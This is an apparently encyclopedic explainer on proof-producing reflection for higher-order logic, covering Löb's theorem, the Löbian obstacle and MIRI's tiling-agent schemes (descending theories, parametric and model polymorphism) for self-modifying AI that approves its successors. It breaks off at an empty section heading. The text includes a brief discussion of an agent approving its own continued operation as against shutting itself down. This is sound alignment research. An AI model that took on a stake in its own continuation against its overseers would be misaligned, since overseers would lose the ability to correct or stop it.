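# Proof-producing reflection for HOL and its use for model polymorphism

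## What is the problem, and which ideas from logic does it need?

A reflection principle is a statement of the form "if φ is provable, then φ is true", where φ is a sentence and "provable" means provable in one fixed system of axioms and rules. Logicians have studied such principles for most of a century, largely because a consistent system with a modest amount of arithmetic cannot prove all of them about itself. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar (2015), describes a program that proves reflection principles for higher-order logic (HOL), which several computer proof checkers use. The program needs one extra assumption, that a very large infinite set exists. Fallenstein and Kumar wanted to use it to verify systems that can replace themselves.

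### An operating system that installs its own successor

"Proof-producing reflection for HOL" uses the example of an operating system with one safety requirement, that it must never overwrite a certain file. The system can replace itself with any program as an update, so without some restriction, the new version could overwrite the file. The system therefore requires every update to come with a formal proof that the update is safe, and it runs a proof checker on that proof before installing anything.

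Suppose an engineer now wants to prove, before shipping, that the file will survive every replacement. Up to the first replacement this is ordinary program verification. After that the engineer has to reason about candidates that nobody has written yet, and the only thing known about such a candidate is that the checker will have accepted its proof. Getting from there to the survival of the file takes two steps:

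1. The checker accepted a proof of "this candidate is safe", so a valid proof of that sentence exists.
2. A valid proof of "this candidate is safe" exists, so the candidate is safe.

Step 1 is about the checker's code, which can have bugs. In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, Harrison recalls an announcement that a theorem prover had solved an open problem, but the supposed solution was later traced to a bug in the prover. Software verification can address this kind of problem. In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues produced a verified implementation of the core of one such checker.

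Step 2 is a reflection principle, which debugging cannot supply. It is easy to overlook because a finished candidate doesn't require it. The engineer could replay that candidate's proof line by line and obtain "this candidate is safe" as a theorem. But to cover all future candidates at once, the argument has to rely only on the fact that a proof exists.

A cautious design would let updates remove the replacement mechanism but not change it. Fallenstein and Kumar note that the engineer then has to establish the two steps only once. If updates may bring a new mechanism, each version in turn needs a reflection principle. Fallenstein and Kumar handle that case with model polymorphism, a scheme from a technical report that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Fallenstein worked, announced in *New report* (2015).

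### HOL, and formulas as data

HOL is a typed logic. *The HOL System LOGIC* (Pitts 2024, in substance from 1991) interprets each type as a non-empty set and each term as an element of such a set. The type bool stands for the set of two truth values, and bool → bool for the set of all functions from that set to itself. A formula is a term of type bool, so "2 + 2 = 4" is a term that stands for true. The logic is "higher-order" because its variables can range over functions and properties as well as individual objects.

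Types can contain variables. If α is a type variable, "α list" is the type of finite lists whose elements have type α. One proof that reversing a list twice gives the original list then covers lists of numbers, lists of truth values and every other kind. Which set such a type denotes depends on the set chosen for its variable, so Pitts treats the type's meaning as a function. For "α list", this function takes a set and returns the set of finite lists of its elements.

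Very little of this is built in. The primitive types are the truth values, an infinite type of "individuals" called ind, and function types built from existing types. Users and the standard libraries define the rest, including the type of natural numbers and even the constant "and".

HOL is also the name of a family of programs, including HOL4, which Fallenstein and Kumar used, and HOL Light. Both descend from a design in which only a small kernel can create theorems. In HOL Light, the kernel is about 400 lines long by Harrison's count. Other code can call the kernel in arbitrarily complex ways. A mistake in that code may cause it to fail to find a proof, but the code cannot create a theorem itself.

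Next comes quotation. The HOL term Suc x stands for the number after x. One can also consider the expression itself, which is not a number but a small tree: a constant with the name "Suc", applied to a variable with the name "x". HOL is perfectly able to describe trees, so one can define within it a data type of HOL expressions, and there the quotation ⌜Suc x⌝ is the object

Comb (Const "Suc" (Fun Num Num)) (Var "x" Num)

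where Comb marks an application and Fun Num Num is the type of functions from numbers to numbers. Older work in logic encodes expressions as numbers, but the idea is the same.

Once formulas are data, proofs are too. A proof is a finite derivation in which each formula either is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, such as deriving s = u from s = t and t = u. The statement "there is a derivation that ends in ⌜φ⌝", written Prov(⌜φ⌝), is then an ordinary mathematical statement about finite objects. It depends only on the shape of formulas, not on what φ means or whether φ is true.

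### Truth in a model

A model gives meaning to a theory. It consists of a set for each type and an element for each constant, chosen so that the axioms are true. For example, a theory might have one constant g, a function from truth values to truth values, and one axiom, g(g(x)) = x for every x. Then g can be either the function that returns its input unchanged or negation. The sentence "g(true) = true" holds in the first model and fails in the second, while "g(true) differs from g(false)" holds in both.

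A soundness theorem for a logic states that everything provable in a theory is true in all of that theory's models. In the toy case, it implies that "g(true) = true" has no proof, since the equation is false in one model. Kumar and colleagues proved inside HOL4 that all of HOL is sound, including the rules for defining new types and constants.

This falls short of reflection in two ways. First, if there are no models, every sentence is true in all of them, even "false". Kumar and colleagues state that soundness does not require any model to exist, which is why they could prove it within HOL. Second, a model may not give the constants their intended meanings. The engineer uses Safe to mean "never overwrites the file", but in some model the same symbol might mean "is shorter than a million lines". The truth of ⌜Safe v⌝ in that model would not show whether program v overwrites the file. Getting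 from "⌜φ⌝ is provable" to φ therefore requires a model that exists and in which the constants of φ mean what they mean to the person using the theorem.

### Gödel's and Löb's theorems

If HOL is consistent, it cannot prove that such a model exists. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system that contains elementary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*). A theory with a model is consistent, so if HOL could prove that HOL has a model, it would prove its own consistency.

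The same theorem hits the reflection principle directly. Let T be a theory of this kind, let Prov mean provability in T, and take φ to be the sentence "false":

1. Reflection for this φ reads: Prov(⌜false⌝) → false.
2. "A implies false" is just another way of writing "not A", so this amounts to: not Prov(⌜false⌝).
3. That is the statement that T is consistent, and T cannot prove it (unless T is inconsistent).

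Even if a theory could prove its own consistency, the proof would be worth little, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. Engineers also have no interest in the sentence "false". Perhaps T can prove reflection for only the useful sentences, such as those about safe programs.

A consistent theory T cannot prove the reflection principle Prov(⌜A⌝) → A for every sentence A. By a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, if T proves the principle for a sentence A, then T also proves A itself, so the principle adds nothing.

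The argument is short enough to give. Write □A for Prov(⌜A⌝). It uses three facts about provability: if T proves A, then T proves □A; T proves that □(A → B) and □A together give □B; and T proves □A → □□A. Assume that T proves □A → A. A standard construction, the diagonal lemma, yields a sentence S that T proves equivalent to "□S → A", so that S amounts to "if S is provable, then A". Then:

1. T proves S → (□S → A), so by the first two facts it proves □S → (□□S → □A).
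2. By the third fact it proves □S → □□S, and hence □S → □A.
3. With the assumption □A → A, it follows that T proves □S → A.
4. But □S → A is equivalent to S, so T proves S, and by the first fact it proves □S.
5. From lines 3 and 4, T proves A.

The online textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* compares this with Curry's paradox, in which the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists" seems to show that Santa Claus exists. Replacing "true" with "provable" turns the paradox into a theorem. Gödel's result is the case where A is "false". A theory that proves its own consistency proves □false → false, and therefore proves "false".

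In the operating system example, suppose the engineer works in the same theory T in which the candidates' proofs are written, and suppose T proved, for every program v, that if "v is safe" is provable in T then v is safe. Let v be a program that overwrites the file in its first instruction. By Löb's theorem, T proves that v is safe. But T also proves that v is not safe, since the effect of the first instruction can be computed in T. So T is inconsistent, and the engineer's verification guarantees nothing. In discussions of self-improving AI, this difficulty in trusting a successor that reasons from the same axioms is called the Löbian obstacle, as explained on LessWrong.

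### Inner and outer HOL

Both theorems restrict what a theory can prove about itself, but they don't prevent a stronger theory from proving reflection for a weaker one. People who want a logic to certify itself settle for this kind of proof. Harrison, for instance, proved HOL consistent in HOL plus a new axiom that supplies a larger universe of sets. He separately proved, in ordinary HOL, that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent.

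Fallenstein and Kumar choose to strengthen the logic in which they reason, so they need to distinguish two instances of HOL. Outer HOL is the logic in which HOL4 proves theorems. Inner HOL is a copy of HOL defined as data within outer HOL. For example, Suc x is a term of outer HOL that stands for a number, while ⌜Suc x⌝ is a term of inner HOL, represented in outer HOL as a tree. The reflection principle, "if ⌜φ⌝ is provable, then φ", connects the two, since its premise is about provability in inner HOL and its conclusion φ is a statement of outer HOL. In the operating system example, the candidates' proofs are in inner HOL and the engineer reasons in outer HOL.

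Inner and outer HOL have the same syntax and rules, but theorems in outer HOL may carry an additional assumption. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, outer HOL needs such an assumption to prove that inner HOL is consistent.

### The result

Fallenstein and Kumar, who was then at the University of Cambridge, presented the work at the Interactive Theorem Proving conference in Nanjing in August 2015. They did the work partly to learn from building such a system. According to MIRI's *New paper*, Fallenstein worried that work on the mathematical theory alone would leave researchers with a poor sense of where the engineering difficulties lie.

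"Proof-producing reflection for HOL and its use for model polymorphism" presents a program that takes a sentence φ of outer HOL and returns the theorem "if ⌜φ⌝ is provable, then φ". The program is "proof-producing" because it generates a new proof for each φ, which HOL4's kernel checks, so nobody has to trust the program itself. By the soundness theorem of Kumar and colleagues, a provable ⌜φ⌝ is true in every model of inner HOL. Most of the new work is in constructing a particular model in which the constants of φ match their outer counterparts, and proving that they match. If ⌜φ⌝ is provable, it is true in this model, and because the constants match, φ is true in outer HOL.

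The method works for false sentences as well as true ones. For a false φ, the theorem implies that inner HOL does not prove ⌜φ⌝, and taking φ to be "false" gives the consistency of inner HOL. By Gödel's theorem, this requires an extra assumption, in this case that there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal larger than the size of the type ind. Such a cardinal is a size of infinity that the usual ways of building bigger sets from smaller ones cannot reach. Set theorists routinely study this large-cardinal assumption, but HOL does not prove it. Proofs in inner HOL may use only the ordinary axioms, so a newly installed version of the operating system could not use the assumption in its own proofs to justify the next version.

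## How can a system trust successors that reason as it does?

Before Fallenstein and Kumar worked in HOL4, researchers at MIRI had studied repeated self-replacement in theory, using idealised agents instead of operating systems. Such an agent acts only when it has a proof that the action achieves its goal. Löb's theorem blocks the obvious proof that would let it approve building another agent that follows the same rule. Model polymorphism is one of several attempts to find a different proof.

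### An agent that acts on proofs

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) introduced "tiling" agents. Such an agent approves the construction of a very similar agent, which can approve another, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

The basic agent has a formal theory T and a goal G, which it either meets or fails to meet. It performs an action b only after it finds a proof in T of b → G, meaning "if the agent does b, it meets G". It accepts any action with such a proof and doesn't look for the best one. If it finds no proof for any action, it takes a default action that its designers have shown to be harmless.

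Suppose agent A can build a second agent, B, with the same theory, goal and rule. A needs a proof in T that building B leads to G. If A could work out which action B will take, it could check that one action without a reflection principle. But B may be more capable than A. Fallenstein and Nate Soares write in a 2015 MIRI report that a self-improving agent has to reason about smarter successors abstractly, because an agent that could predict their actions in detail would already be as smart as they are. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

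LessWrong's reference page *Vingean reflection* illustrates the principle with the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers knew how it searched through possible continuations, which gave them good reason to expect strong play but not any particular move. In the theory of tiling agents, the principle becomes the rule that an agent A's proofs may refer to the action of its successor B only inside a quantifier, as in "for every action b that B might take".

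The standard model of a rational agent, which maximises expected utility, does not respect this limit. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a post written after a MIRI workshop, gives the example of backward induction, which has to settle every later decision before the first. Formal proof fits better, because one can prove a fact about everything a program might do without running it. Fallenstein and Soares doubt that real systems would act entirely on formal proofs, but use them as the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

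With □ for "T proves", A's argument about B goes like this:

1. If B takes an action b other than the default, then □(b → G), because B's rule demands it.
2. If □(b → G), then b → G.
3. B takes b, so G.

A can establish line 1 by inspecting B's source code, and line 3 is elementary logic. Line 2 is the reflection principle for T, and A needs to prove it in T itself. By Löb's theorem, if T proves line 2 for every b, then T also proves b → G for every b. A's rule would then permit any action, however destructive.

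Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, found the same gap in an agent with graded outcomes. In their design, a "suggester" that may be clever but need not be trusted proposes an action and a proof that the action's expected utility is at least that of a fallback action. The agent checks the proof and takes the fallback if the proof is invalid. If the fallback is to do nothing, the agent should never do worse than it would by doing nothing.

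Suppose the suggester proposes to install a new agent of the same design. The proof must then show that the action installs the new agent, that the new fallback is at least as good as the old one, and that whatever the new agent accepts is at least as good as the new fallback. The first two claims are about the environment. The third requires reflection, and if T could supply it for its own proofs, then by Löb's theorem T would prove that every action, however bad, is at least as good as the new fallback.

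### The danger of too much trust

Adding line 2 to T as an axiom would make T inconsistent, by Gödel's second theorem. Such a T exists, because the diagonal lemma allows a theory to have axioms about provability in itself. Fallenstein and Soares give an example of the resulting bad decisions that hardly depends on formal logic.

In the procrastination paradox, an agent's goal is for somebody to press a certain button, at any time. The agent can press it now or do nothing, in which case it faces the same choice at the next step with the same code. It reasons that its later self will either press the button or have an argument that somebody will press it later still. It concludes that somebody will press the button either way, so it may as well wait. The same reasoning applies at every step, so the agent never presses the button.

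An agent that uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, cannot complete this reasoning because ZFC does not prove reflection for ZFC, so it presses the button. The Löbian obstacle is useful here, and removing it carelessly would bring the paradox back. A solution has to let an agent approve a sound successor without letting a chain of agents pass the work on forever.

### Descending trust

The simplest way around Löb's theorem is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC. Let Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus, for every formula φ, the axiom that for every number x, if Tₙ proves φ(x), then φ(x). None of these theories proves reflection for itself, so Löb's theorem does not apply. All of them are consistent if a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists.

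An agent that uses T₇ can then approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven replacements, the agent uses T₀ and has no reflection axiom left. Fallenstein and Soares call this "solution" not particularly satisfactory. Starting from T₁₀₀ only delays the problem, and every replacement uses up a level, even one that only corrects a spelling mistake. Continuing the numbering into the infinite ordinals doesn't help either, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

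### Descent without end

Herreshoff found an infinite sequence of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, … in which each Tₙ proves reflection for Tₙ₊₁. Each successor uses the next theory in the sequence, so systems can keep replacing themselves indefinitely. The construction makes trust depend on the discovery of a contradiction in ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice), which presumably never happens.

In outline, number all possible proofs, and let Tₙ be ordinary arithmetic plus an axiom of this form for every formula φ:

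if none of the first n proofs derives a contradiction in ZF, then for every x, if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ(x), then φ(x).

If ZF is consistent, the first n proofs contain no contradiction. Tₙ can prove this by a finite computation, which gives it reflection for Tₙ₊₁.

These theories are consistent if ZF is. Suppose proof number 1,000 did derive a contradiction in ZF. Then the "if" condition in the axiom would be false from T₁₀₀₀ onwards, and those theories would amount to plain arithmetic, which is sound. T₉₉₉ would assert reflection for a sound theory, so it would be sound too, and so would every earlier theory back to T₀. The same argument works for any other proof number, so ZF plus the statement "ZF is inconsistent" proves that every Tₙ is consistent. If some Tₙ did contain a contradiction, ZF could verify this by computation, so "ZF is inconsistent" would lead to a contradiction in ZF. ZF would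 then prove its own consistency, which is impossible by Gödel's theorem unless ZF is inconsistent.

Unfortunately, each Tₙ also proves that ZF is inconsistent. Let the strengthened theories be the Tₙ with the added axiom "ZF is consistent". Each strengthened theory proves that the next one is consistent, because if the next one were inconsistent, Tₙ₊₁ would prove that ZF is inconsistent, and by reflection ZF would be inconsistent, contradicting the added axiom. Let D be the statement that all the strengthened theories are inconsistent. If arithmetic proved D, each strengthened theory would prove the next one both inconsistent and consistent, so D would be true. Arithmetic can carry out this argument, so it proves □D → D, where □ now means provability in arithmetic. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic therefore proves D. This means that "ZF is consistent" contradicts every Tₙ, so every Tₙ proves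 that ZF is inconsistent.

The agent bases its decisions on a statement that almost every mathematician takes to be false, which is a problem in itself. The statement also leads to the procrastination paradox. The agent can prove that the chain of trust ends at the first contradiction in ZF, where some later agent will have no successor to rely on and will have to press the button. If ZF is consistent, there is no such agent. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* calls Marcello Herreshoff's sequence "Marcello's Waterfall" and lists the paradox as its main defect.

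Fallenstein improved on it in 2013 with an infinite sequence of theories that prove only true statements. Each theory proves that the next is consistent, which is weaker than full reflection but enough for a useful class of sentences. Fallenstein and Soares describe these as sentences of the form "for every number m, ψ(m)", where a computer can check ψ(m) for each m. For example, ψ(m) could be "up to time m, the AI does not destroy the world", in a computable environment. If a consistent theory proves such a sentence, the sentence is true, because if ψ(m) were false for some m, a finite computation would show this and the theory would prove it too, contradicting itself.

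"Somebody eventually presses the button" does not have this form. An agent with such a theory can therefore trust its successors to avoid a disaster, but cannot in general trust them to get something done. Fallenstein and Soares show that the method can still handle comparisons of total future reward, provided that rewards are discounted over time and all quantities are rational and computable. The sequence otherwise works like Herreshoff's, and no agent in it can approve a successor with exactly its own theory.

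### Parametric polymorphism

Fallenstein's other proposal, parametric polymorphism, keeps one theory for all the agents. (The name has nothing to do with the type variables of HOL.) The theory, Tκ, is ordinary arithmetic with one new constant, κ, which stands for some natural number. No axiom gives its value. For every formula φ(x), which may itself mention κ, Tκ has this axiom:

if κ is greater than 0 and φ(x) is provable in Tκ, then φ(x) holds with κ replaced by κ − 1.

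"Provable in Tκ" covers proofs that use these same axioms, so Tκ refers to itself. For example, let φ be "the file survives the next κ steps". If κ > 0 and Tκ proves φ, then Tκ lets us conclude that the file survives the next κ − 1 steps.

We can show by induction that the theory Tκ is sound. For every natural number n, all its axioms are true in the ordinary natural numbers when κ stands for n.

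1. For n = 0, the new axioms all begin with the false condition κ > 0, so they are true. The axioms of arithmetic are true as always.
2. Suppose that all the axioms are true when κ is n. Then everything provable in Tκ is true when κ is n.
3. Now let κ be n + 1, and suppose that Tκ proves φ(x) for some x. By line 2, φ(x) is true when κ is n. But n is κ − 1, so φ(x) with κ replaced by κ − 1 is true. This is what the new axiom asserts.

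So Tκ has a model for every value of κ and is therefore consistent. The proof requires no large cardinals, at least when the theory starts from arithmetic.

Löb's theorem still holds for Tκ, but it doesn't make Tκ inconsistent. For a sentence A that doesn't mention κ, the new axiom is κ > 0 → (□A → A). Deriving □A → A from this would require proving κ > 0 in Tκ, which is impossible because κ > 0 is false in the model where κ is 0.

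An agent can use Tκ if its safety condition also mentions κ. It performs an action only if Tκ proves that nothing bad will happen in the next κ steps. Suppose that agent A considers building B, which will follow the same rule from the next step on. If κ = 0, there is nothing to prove. If κ > 0, A checks directly that building B does no harm during the first step. At the next step B takes some action b, and B's rule ensures that Tκ proves b safe for the next κ steps. By the new axiom, b is safe for κ − 1 steps. Together with the first step, this makes the κ steps that A's rule requires.

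If κ were 5, A would justify one step itself and rely on B's proof for the other four. But A's proof does not mention 5 or any other value. B can use the same proof to build C, with the same theory and the same rule, and the chain can continue indefinitely. Each reflection loses one unit, but one step has also passed, so the two cancel.

When the agent approves an action, Tκ has proved that the action is safe for κ steps. Whatever Tκ proves is true for every value of κ, so the action is safe for any number of steps. A disaster 1,000 steps later, for example, would contradict the case where κ is 1,000. The agent cannot draw this conclusion itself, because it cannot prove that κ is at least 1,000. The conclusion comes from the soundness proof, which somebody outside the system has to accept.

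Soundness also prevents the procrastination paradox. An agent that always waited would need a proof in Tκ of the false claim that waiting leads to somebody pressing the button. But if nobody can reach the button until tomorrow, the agent has to prove that its successor will press it, and the proof has to cover the case κ = 0, where the new axioms don't help. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* therefore describes such an agent as trusting itself on only a subset of its goals. That subset includes the operating system's safety requirement that no version ever overwrites the file.

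### From κ to models

Model polymorphism, from the 2015 report by Fallenstein and Soares, keeps the counting argument but requires a proof that the successor can be trusted, which was an axiom in Tκ.

In parametric polymorphism the models appear only in the soundness proof. The agents themselves just apply the new axioms. In model polymorphism the agents use an ordinary theory, with no special constant and no axiom about its own proofs, and existence of models becomes part of their reasoning. In place of κ there is an ordinary variable t, and a candidate v must come with a proof of one sentence:

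for every t, if H(t), then v is safe for t updates.

H(t) is a hypothesis about how large the universe of sets is (in the HOL4 version, a number of nested inaccessible cardinals). H(t + 1) implies that the theory has a model in which H(t) is true.

Suppose that somebody has verified an operating system v₀ up to its first replacement and that H(3) holds. Let v be any candidate whose proof the checker accepts.

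1. By H(3), the theory has a model in which H(2) is true.
2. The sentence about v is provable, so by the soundness theorem it is true in this model.
3. With t = 2, it follows that "v is safe for 2 updates" is true in the model.
4. If these words mean the same in the model as outside it, v is in fact safe for 2 updates.
5. Since v was an arbitrary candidate, v₀ is safe for 3 updates.

To show that v₀ is safe for 4 updates, one starts from H(4) and applies the same sentence in a model where H(3) is true. Roughly speaking, Fallenstein and Kumar use the name "model polymorphism" because their proof may construct a slightly different model for each t. Because the sentence covers every t, v can require the same sentence of its own successors.

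The hypothesis has to provide models because a model in which the constants have their intended meanings justifies trust in any sentence built from those constants. Assuming only that the theory together with H(t) is consistent would be weaker, but it would justify trust only in sentences of the kind that Fallenstein's 2013 sequence can handle, where a computer can check each instance. Using models requires line 4, the match of meanings. This line has no counterpart in parametric polymorphism because every model of Tκ used in the soundness proof consists of the same natural numbers.

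Model polymorphism can also use an existing proof checker such as HOL4, whereas a checker for Tκ would need unfamiliar axioms built into it, and its users would have to accept the soundness proof for them. But someone has to assume H(t) for every t, and this assumption is not part of HOL itself. Fallenstein and Kumar chose inaccessible cardinals for this, although they note that a model of HOL requires strictly less.

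Writers on the subject sometimes conflate the two schemes. The workshop post treats "parametric polymorphism" as the earlier name of model polymorphism. In reviews of MIRI's papers published by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, one reviewer of "Proof-producing reflection for HOL" referred to "parametric model polymorphism" and said that the idea had not appeared in peer-reviewed work. MIRI replied that it had, in the 2014 conference paper by Fallenstein and Soares. The reviewer seems to have been right on this point, because that paper does not mention polymorphism of either kind. Its partial solutions are the descent from T₇ and Fallenstein's infinite sequence.

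### Trusting an exact copy

*Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* compares the proposals on some tests beyond the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. In one, an agent with a strict safety requirement examines its own code. If it cannot prove that it will remain safe, it has a reason to shut itself down. An agent from one of the infinite sequences can avoid this by rewriting itself to use the next theory, but it would have to do so every time it examined its code. Under model polymorphism, an agent can approve its own continued operation without changing itself. Yudkowsky objected that this passes the test only technically, because the agent trusts its future versions only because they are in the future.

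A second test gives the objection some force. An agent faces a hard decision and sees an exact copy of itself, in the same situation, settle on action b. The agent can prove that its copy takes only actions the copy has proved safe. Doing b as well would save a lot of work, but model polymorphism does not allow it. In terms of κ, the copy has a proof that b is safe for κ steps, from which the agent can infer safety for only κ − 1 steps, while its rule requires κ. A successor would act one step later, which would make up the difference, but the copy acts now.

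Not everyone considers this a fault. A commenter on the post imagined a perfect predictor that tells the agent it is about to take action b. If the agent could trust its own reasoning without restriction, it would infer that b must be safe and do it, for any b, even though nobody had checked it. The commenter wanted a guarantee that for every decision, some version of the agent has actually done the verification, and so thought model polymorphism was on the right track. The post's author then narrowed the test to copies that reach their decision without imitating anyone. Even then, an agent under model polymorphism has to find its own proof.

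## How is a HOL statement tied to its copy inside HOL?

Model polymorphism works only if words mean the same in a model as they do outside it. In HOL4 this has to be a theorem, even for a sentence such as "v is safe for 2 updates". Fallenstein and Kumar prove it with a map from the objects of outer HOL to sets and a program that shows, term by term, that the map agrees with the model.

### What a quoted term means

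The definition of meaning came from earlier work. In 2006, Harrison defined the syntax, rules and semantics of HOL within HOL Light, but with a fixed vocabulary. The only types were truth values, individuals and functions, and the only constants were equality and a choice operator. "And" and "for all" were abbreviations for longer terms. The engineer of an operating system also needs to define new constants, such as Safe.

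*HOL with Definitions* (Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, 2014) added the rules for defining new types and constants. In that version each constant carried its own definition, which tied its meaning to the term the definition supplied. Kumar and colleagues later moved the definitions into a separate list, the context, and made the meanings of constants a parameter. A constant may then mean anything that satisfies the axioms its definition introduced. Fallenstein and Kumar need this freedom to choose meanings that match outer HOL.

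Inner HOL derives sequents, which have the form

(thy, hs) |- c

where c is a formula, hs is a list of hypotheses and thy is a theory. The theory consists of axioms and a signature, which lists the available constants with their types and the available type operators with the number of arguments each takes. There are ten rules of inference, and any axiom of thy also counts as provable. One of the rules, for example, takes "p = q" and "p" and yields "q".

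The function termsem ("term semantics") takes a term of inner HOL and returns a set. Its result depends on the signature s, on an interpretation i, which gives meanings to type operators and constants, and on a valuation v, which gives meanings to type variables and free variables. There are four kinds of term, so the definition has four cases:

- A variable means whatever v assigns to it.
- A constant means whatever i assigns to its name, given the sets that stand for its type variables. For the function that reverses lists, i receives the name and a set of possible elements, and returns the reversal function for lists over that set.
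- An application f x means the result of applying the meaning of f, which is a set-theoretic function, to the meaning of x.
- An abstraction λx. t means the function that takes each element m of the type of x to the meaning of t when x stands for m.

In set theory, a function is a set of pairs. If x ranges over the truth values, λx. x stands for the set {(True, True), (False, False)}, where True and False are two fixed sets.

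A sequent is valid, written (thy, hs) |= c, if c means True whenever all the hypotheses do, in every model of thy and for every valuation. The soundness theorem is then short:

if (thy, hs) |- c, then (thy, hs) |= c.

Kumar and colleagues proved the inference rules sound by induction on derivations, checking that each rule leads from valid sequents to valid sequents. For most rules this is a small calculation with termsem. The rule that replaces type variables by types is harder because variable names can clash. HOL treats two variables as different if they have the same name but different types. For example, if the first x in λx. x has type bool and the second has type α, the term is a constant function. Simply replacing α with bool would make the two variables the same and turn the term into the identity function, so the rule has to rename one of them first.

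This matters because, according to Harrison, almost all implementation bugs in HOL Light and its relatives had involved renaming variables. Harrison's main lemma about the rule took 377 lines of proof script. Kumar and colleagues reduced the proof to 47 lines, plus 166 lines about clashes, by translating terms into a notation that replaces the names of bound variables with numbers.

### Why the universe of sets is a variable

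The sets that termsem returns must be elements of some type of outer HOL. Harrison constructed a particular type for this purpose. Kumar and colleagues use a type variable, which Fallenstein and Kumar write as μ, together with a variable mem for the membership relation, so that mem a x means "a is a member of x". Theorems about meaning then carry the assumption that mem obeys the usual axioms of set theory. (HOL users also call predicates "sets". The set of even numbers in that sense is a function from numbers to truth values, whereas a set in μ is a single object that can be a member of other sets.)

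In Harrison's consistency proof without a new axiom, the type is countably infinite, and HOL can prove that it contains no infinite set. A theorem that assumed such a set would therefore be vacuously true.

Kumar and colleagues give an example of a countable universe. Let a number n count as a member of a number m if the nth binary digit of m is 1, counting from zero at the right. Then 5, which is 101 in binary, is the set whose members are 0 and 2, and 0 is the empty set. All the axioms they need hold here except the one that asserts an infinite set. By Gödel's theorem, HOL cannot prove that some universe satisfies that axiom too. But if the universe is a variable, HOL cannot refute the axiom either, so it makes sense to assume it.

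The variable μ is also useful for reflection because Fallenstein and Kumar can prove theorems about μ first and determine later how large it has to be.

### The map from objects to sets

In outer HOL, the number 3 is an object of type num. In a model of inner HOL, the term ⌜3⌝ denotes some element of μ, but the definition of termsem does not determine which one. Stating that the two match requires a map from num to μ that takes each number to the set that stands for it. Fallenstein and Kumar define a single constant, to_inner, that supplies such a map for almost every type.

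Not every map will do. A map f from a type α to μ is well formed if it is a bijection between the objects of type α and the members of some set x:

wf_to_inner f ⟺ ∃x. BIJ f U(:α) {a | mem a x}

Here U(:α) is the collection of everything of type α. If f sent 2 and 3 to the same set, ⌜2 = 3⌝ would be true in the model. If x had a member that was not the image of any number, "every number is either 0 or the successor of a number" could fail in the model, because "every number" in inner HOL covers all the members of x. If the images did not make up a set in μ, the type num would have nothing to denote, since the meaning of a type is also an element of μ.

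The definition of to_inner doesn't construct a well-formed map, but merely picks one:

to_inner ty = tag ty ∘ (εf. wf_to_inner f)

The symbol ε is HOL's Hilbert choice operator. The term εf. P f denotes some object with the property P if there is one, and an arbitrary object otherwise. The definition of to_inner therefore does not specify which set represents 3, nor does it need to. The same definition works for numbers, lists and any type a user defines later, without a separate encoding for each. For a given type, to_inner always denotes the same map, so two occurrences of to_inner Num in a theorem are equal.

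If μ is too small to hold a copy of α, there is no well-formed map to choose, so to_inner is useless at that type. Theorems that use to_inner therefore assume wf_to_inner (to_inner ty).

The argument ty is the inner name of the type, such as Num, and "tag ty" attaches this name to every set that the chosen map returns. Without the tags, two types might map to the same set. Suppose that a user has defined a type "time" as a copy of the numbers, and that num and time both map to the set x. The term εn. true denotes some unspecified number and εt. true some unspecified time, and their images need not be the same. But ε is a single constant with a type variable, and the interpretation receives only the constant's name and the set x, so it would have to return the same meaning at both types. With tags the two sets differ, so the interpretation can return a different meaning for each. According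 to MIRI, HOL's polymorphism was the source of the most important difficulty that earlier theoretical work had not made obvious.

Truth values and functions need maps of their own, because the semantics of HOL already fixes what their types mean. A map picked by Hilbert choice might send "true" to any set whatever, but the semantics requires True. So for truth values there is an explicit definition:

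bool_to_inner b = if b then True else False

For functions, let ina and inb be the maps for the argument type and the result type, and write range ina for the set of all images under ina. Then the copy of a function f is

fun_to_inner ina inb f = Abstract (range ina) (range inb) (λx. inb (f (ina⁻¹ x)))

where Abstract turns a rule into a set of pairs. The copy takes a set x, finds the outer object that x stands for, applies f to that object, and returns the set that stands for the result. The copy of the successor function Suc, for instance, takes the set for 4 to the set for 5. For functions of several arguments one nests the construction, so a relation between numbers uses fun_to_inner (to_inner Num) (fun_to_inner (to_inner Num) bool_to_inner).

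Fallenstein and Kumar prove once and for all that these two special maps are well formed. For functions, this depends on the semantics giving num → num the set of all functions on the copied numbers. Some treatments of higher-order logic also allow Henkin models, in which a function type may lack some of the functions. Benzmüller and Kirchner (2026), in *HOL in HOL*, construct a Henkin model that has at least n individuals for every number n but in which the axiom of infinity is false, because the model lacks the kind of function on the individuals that the axiom requires. In such a model, "there is a function" would not mean the same as it does outside it.

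The type μ itself cannot have a copy in μ. Suppose f were a well-formed map from μ to μ, so that it paired all the elements of μ with the members of some set x.

1. Let r be the set of those members of x that have the form f(b) for some b such that f(b) is not a member of b. The axioms of set theory allow any property to carve out a subset of x, so r exists.
2. Since r is an element of μ, f(r) is a member of x.
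3. No other element of μ has the same image as r. So f(r) is a member of r exactly if it is not a member of r, which is a contradiction.

The same holds for types built from μ that are at least as large, such as the type of mem. Fallenstein and Kumar exclude every type that depends on μ, but this rules out less than it seems to. Statements about what inner HOL can prove are only about trees, so they can still be copied. Statements about what a term of inner HOL means in μ have no copy in the same μ.

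### Certificate theorems

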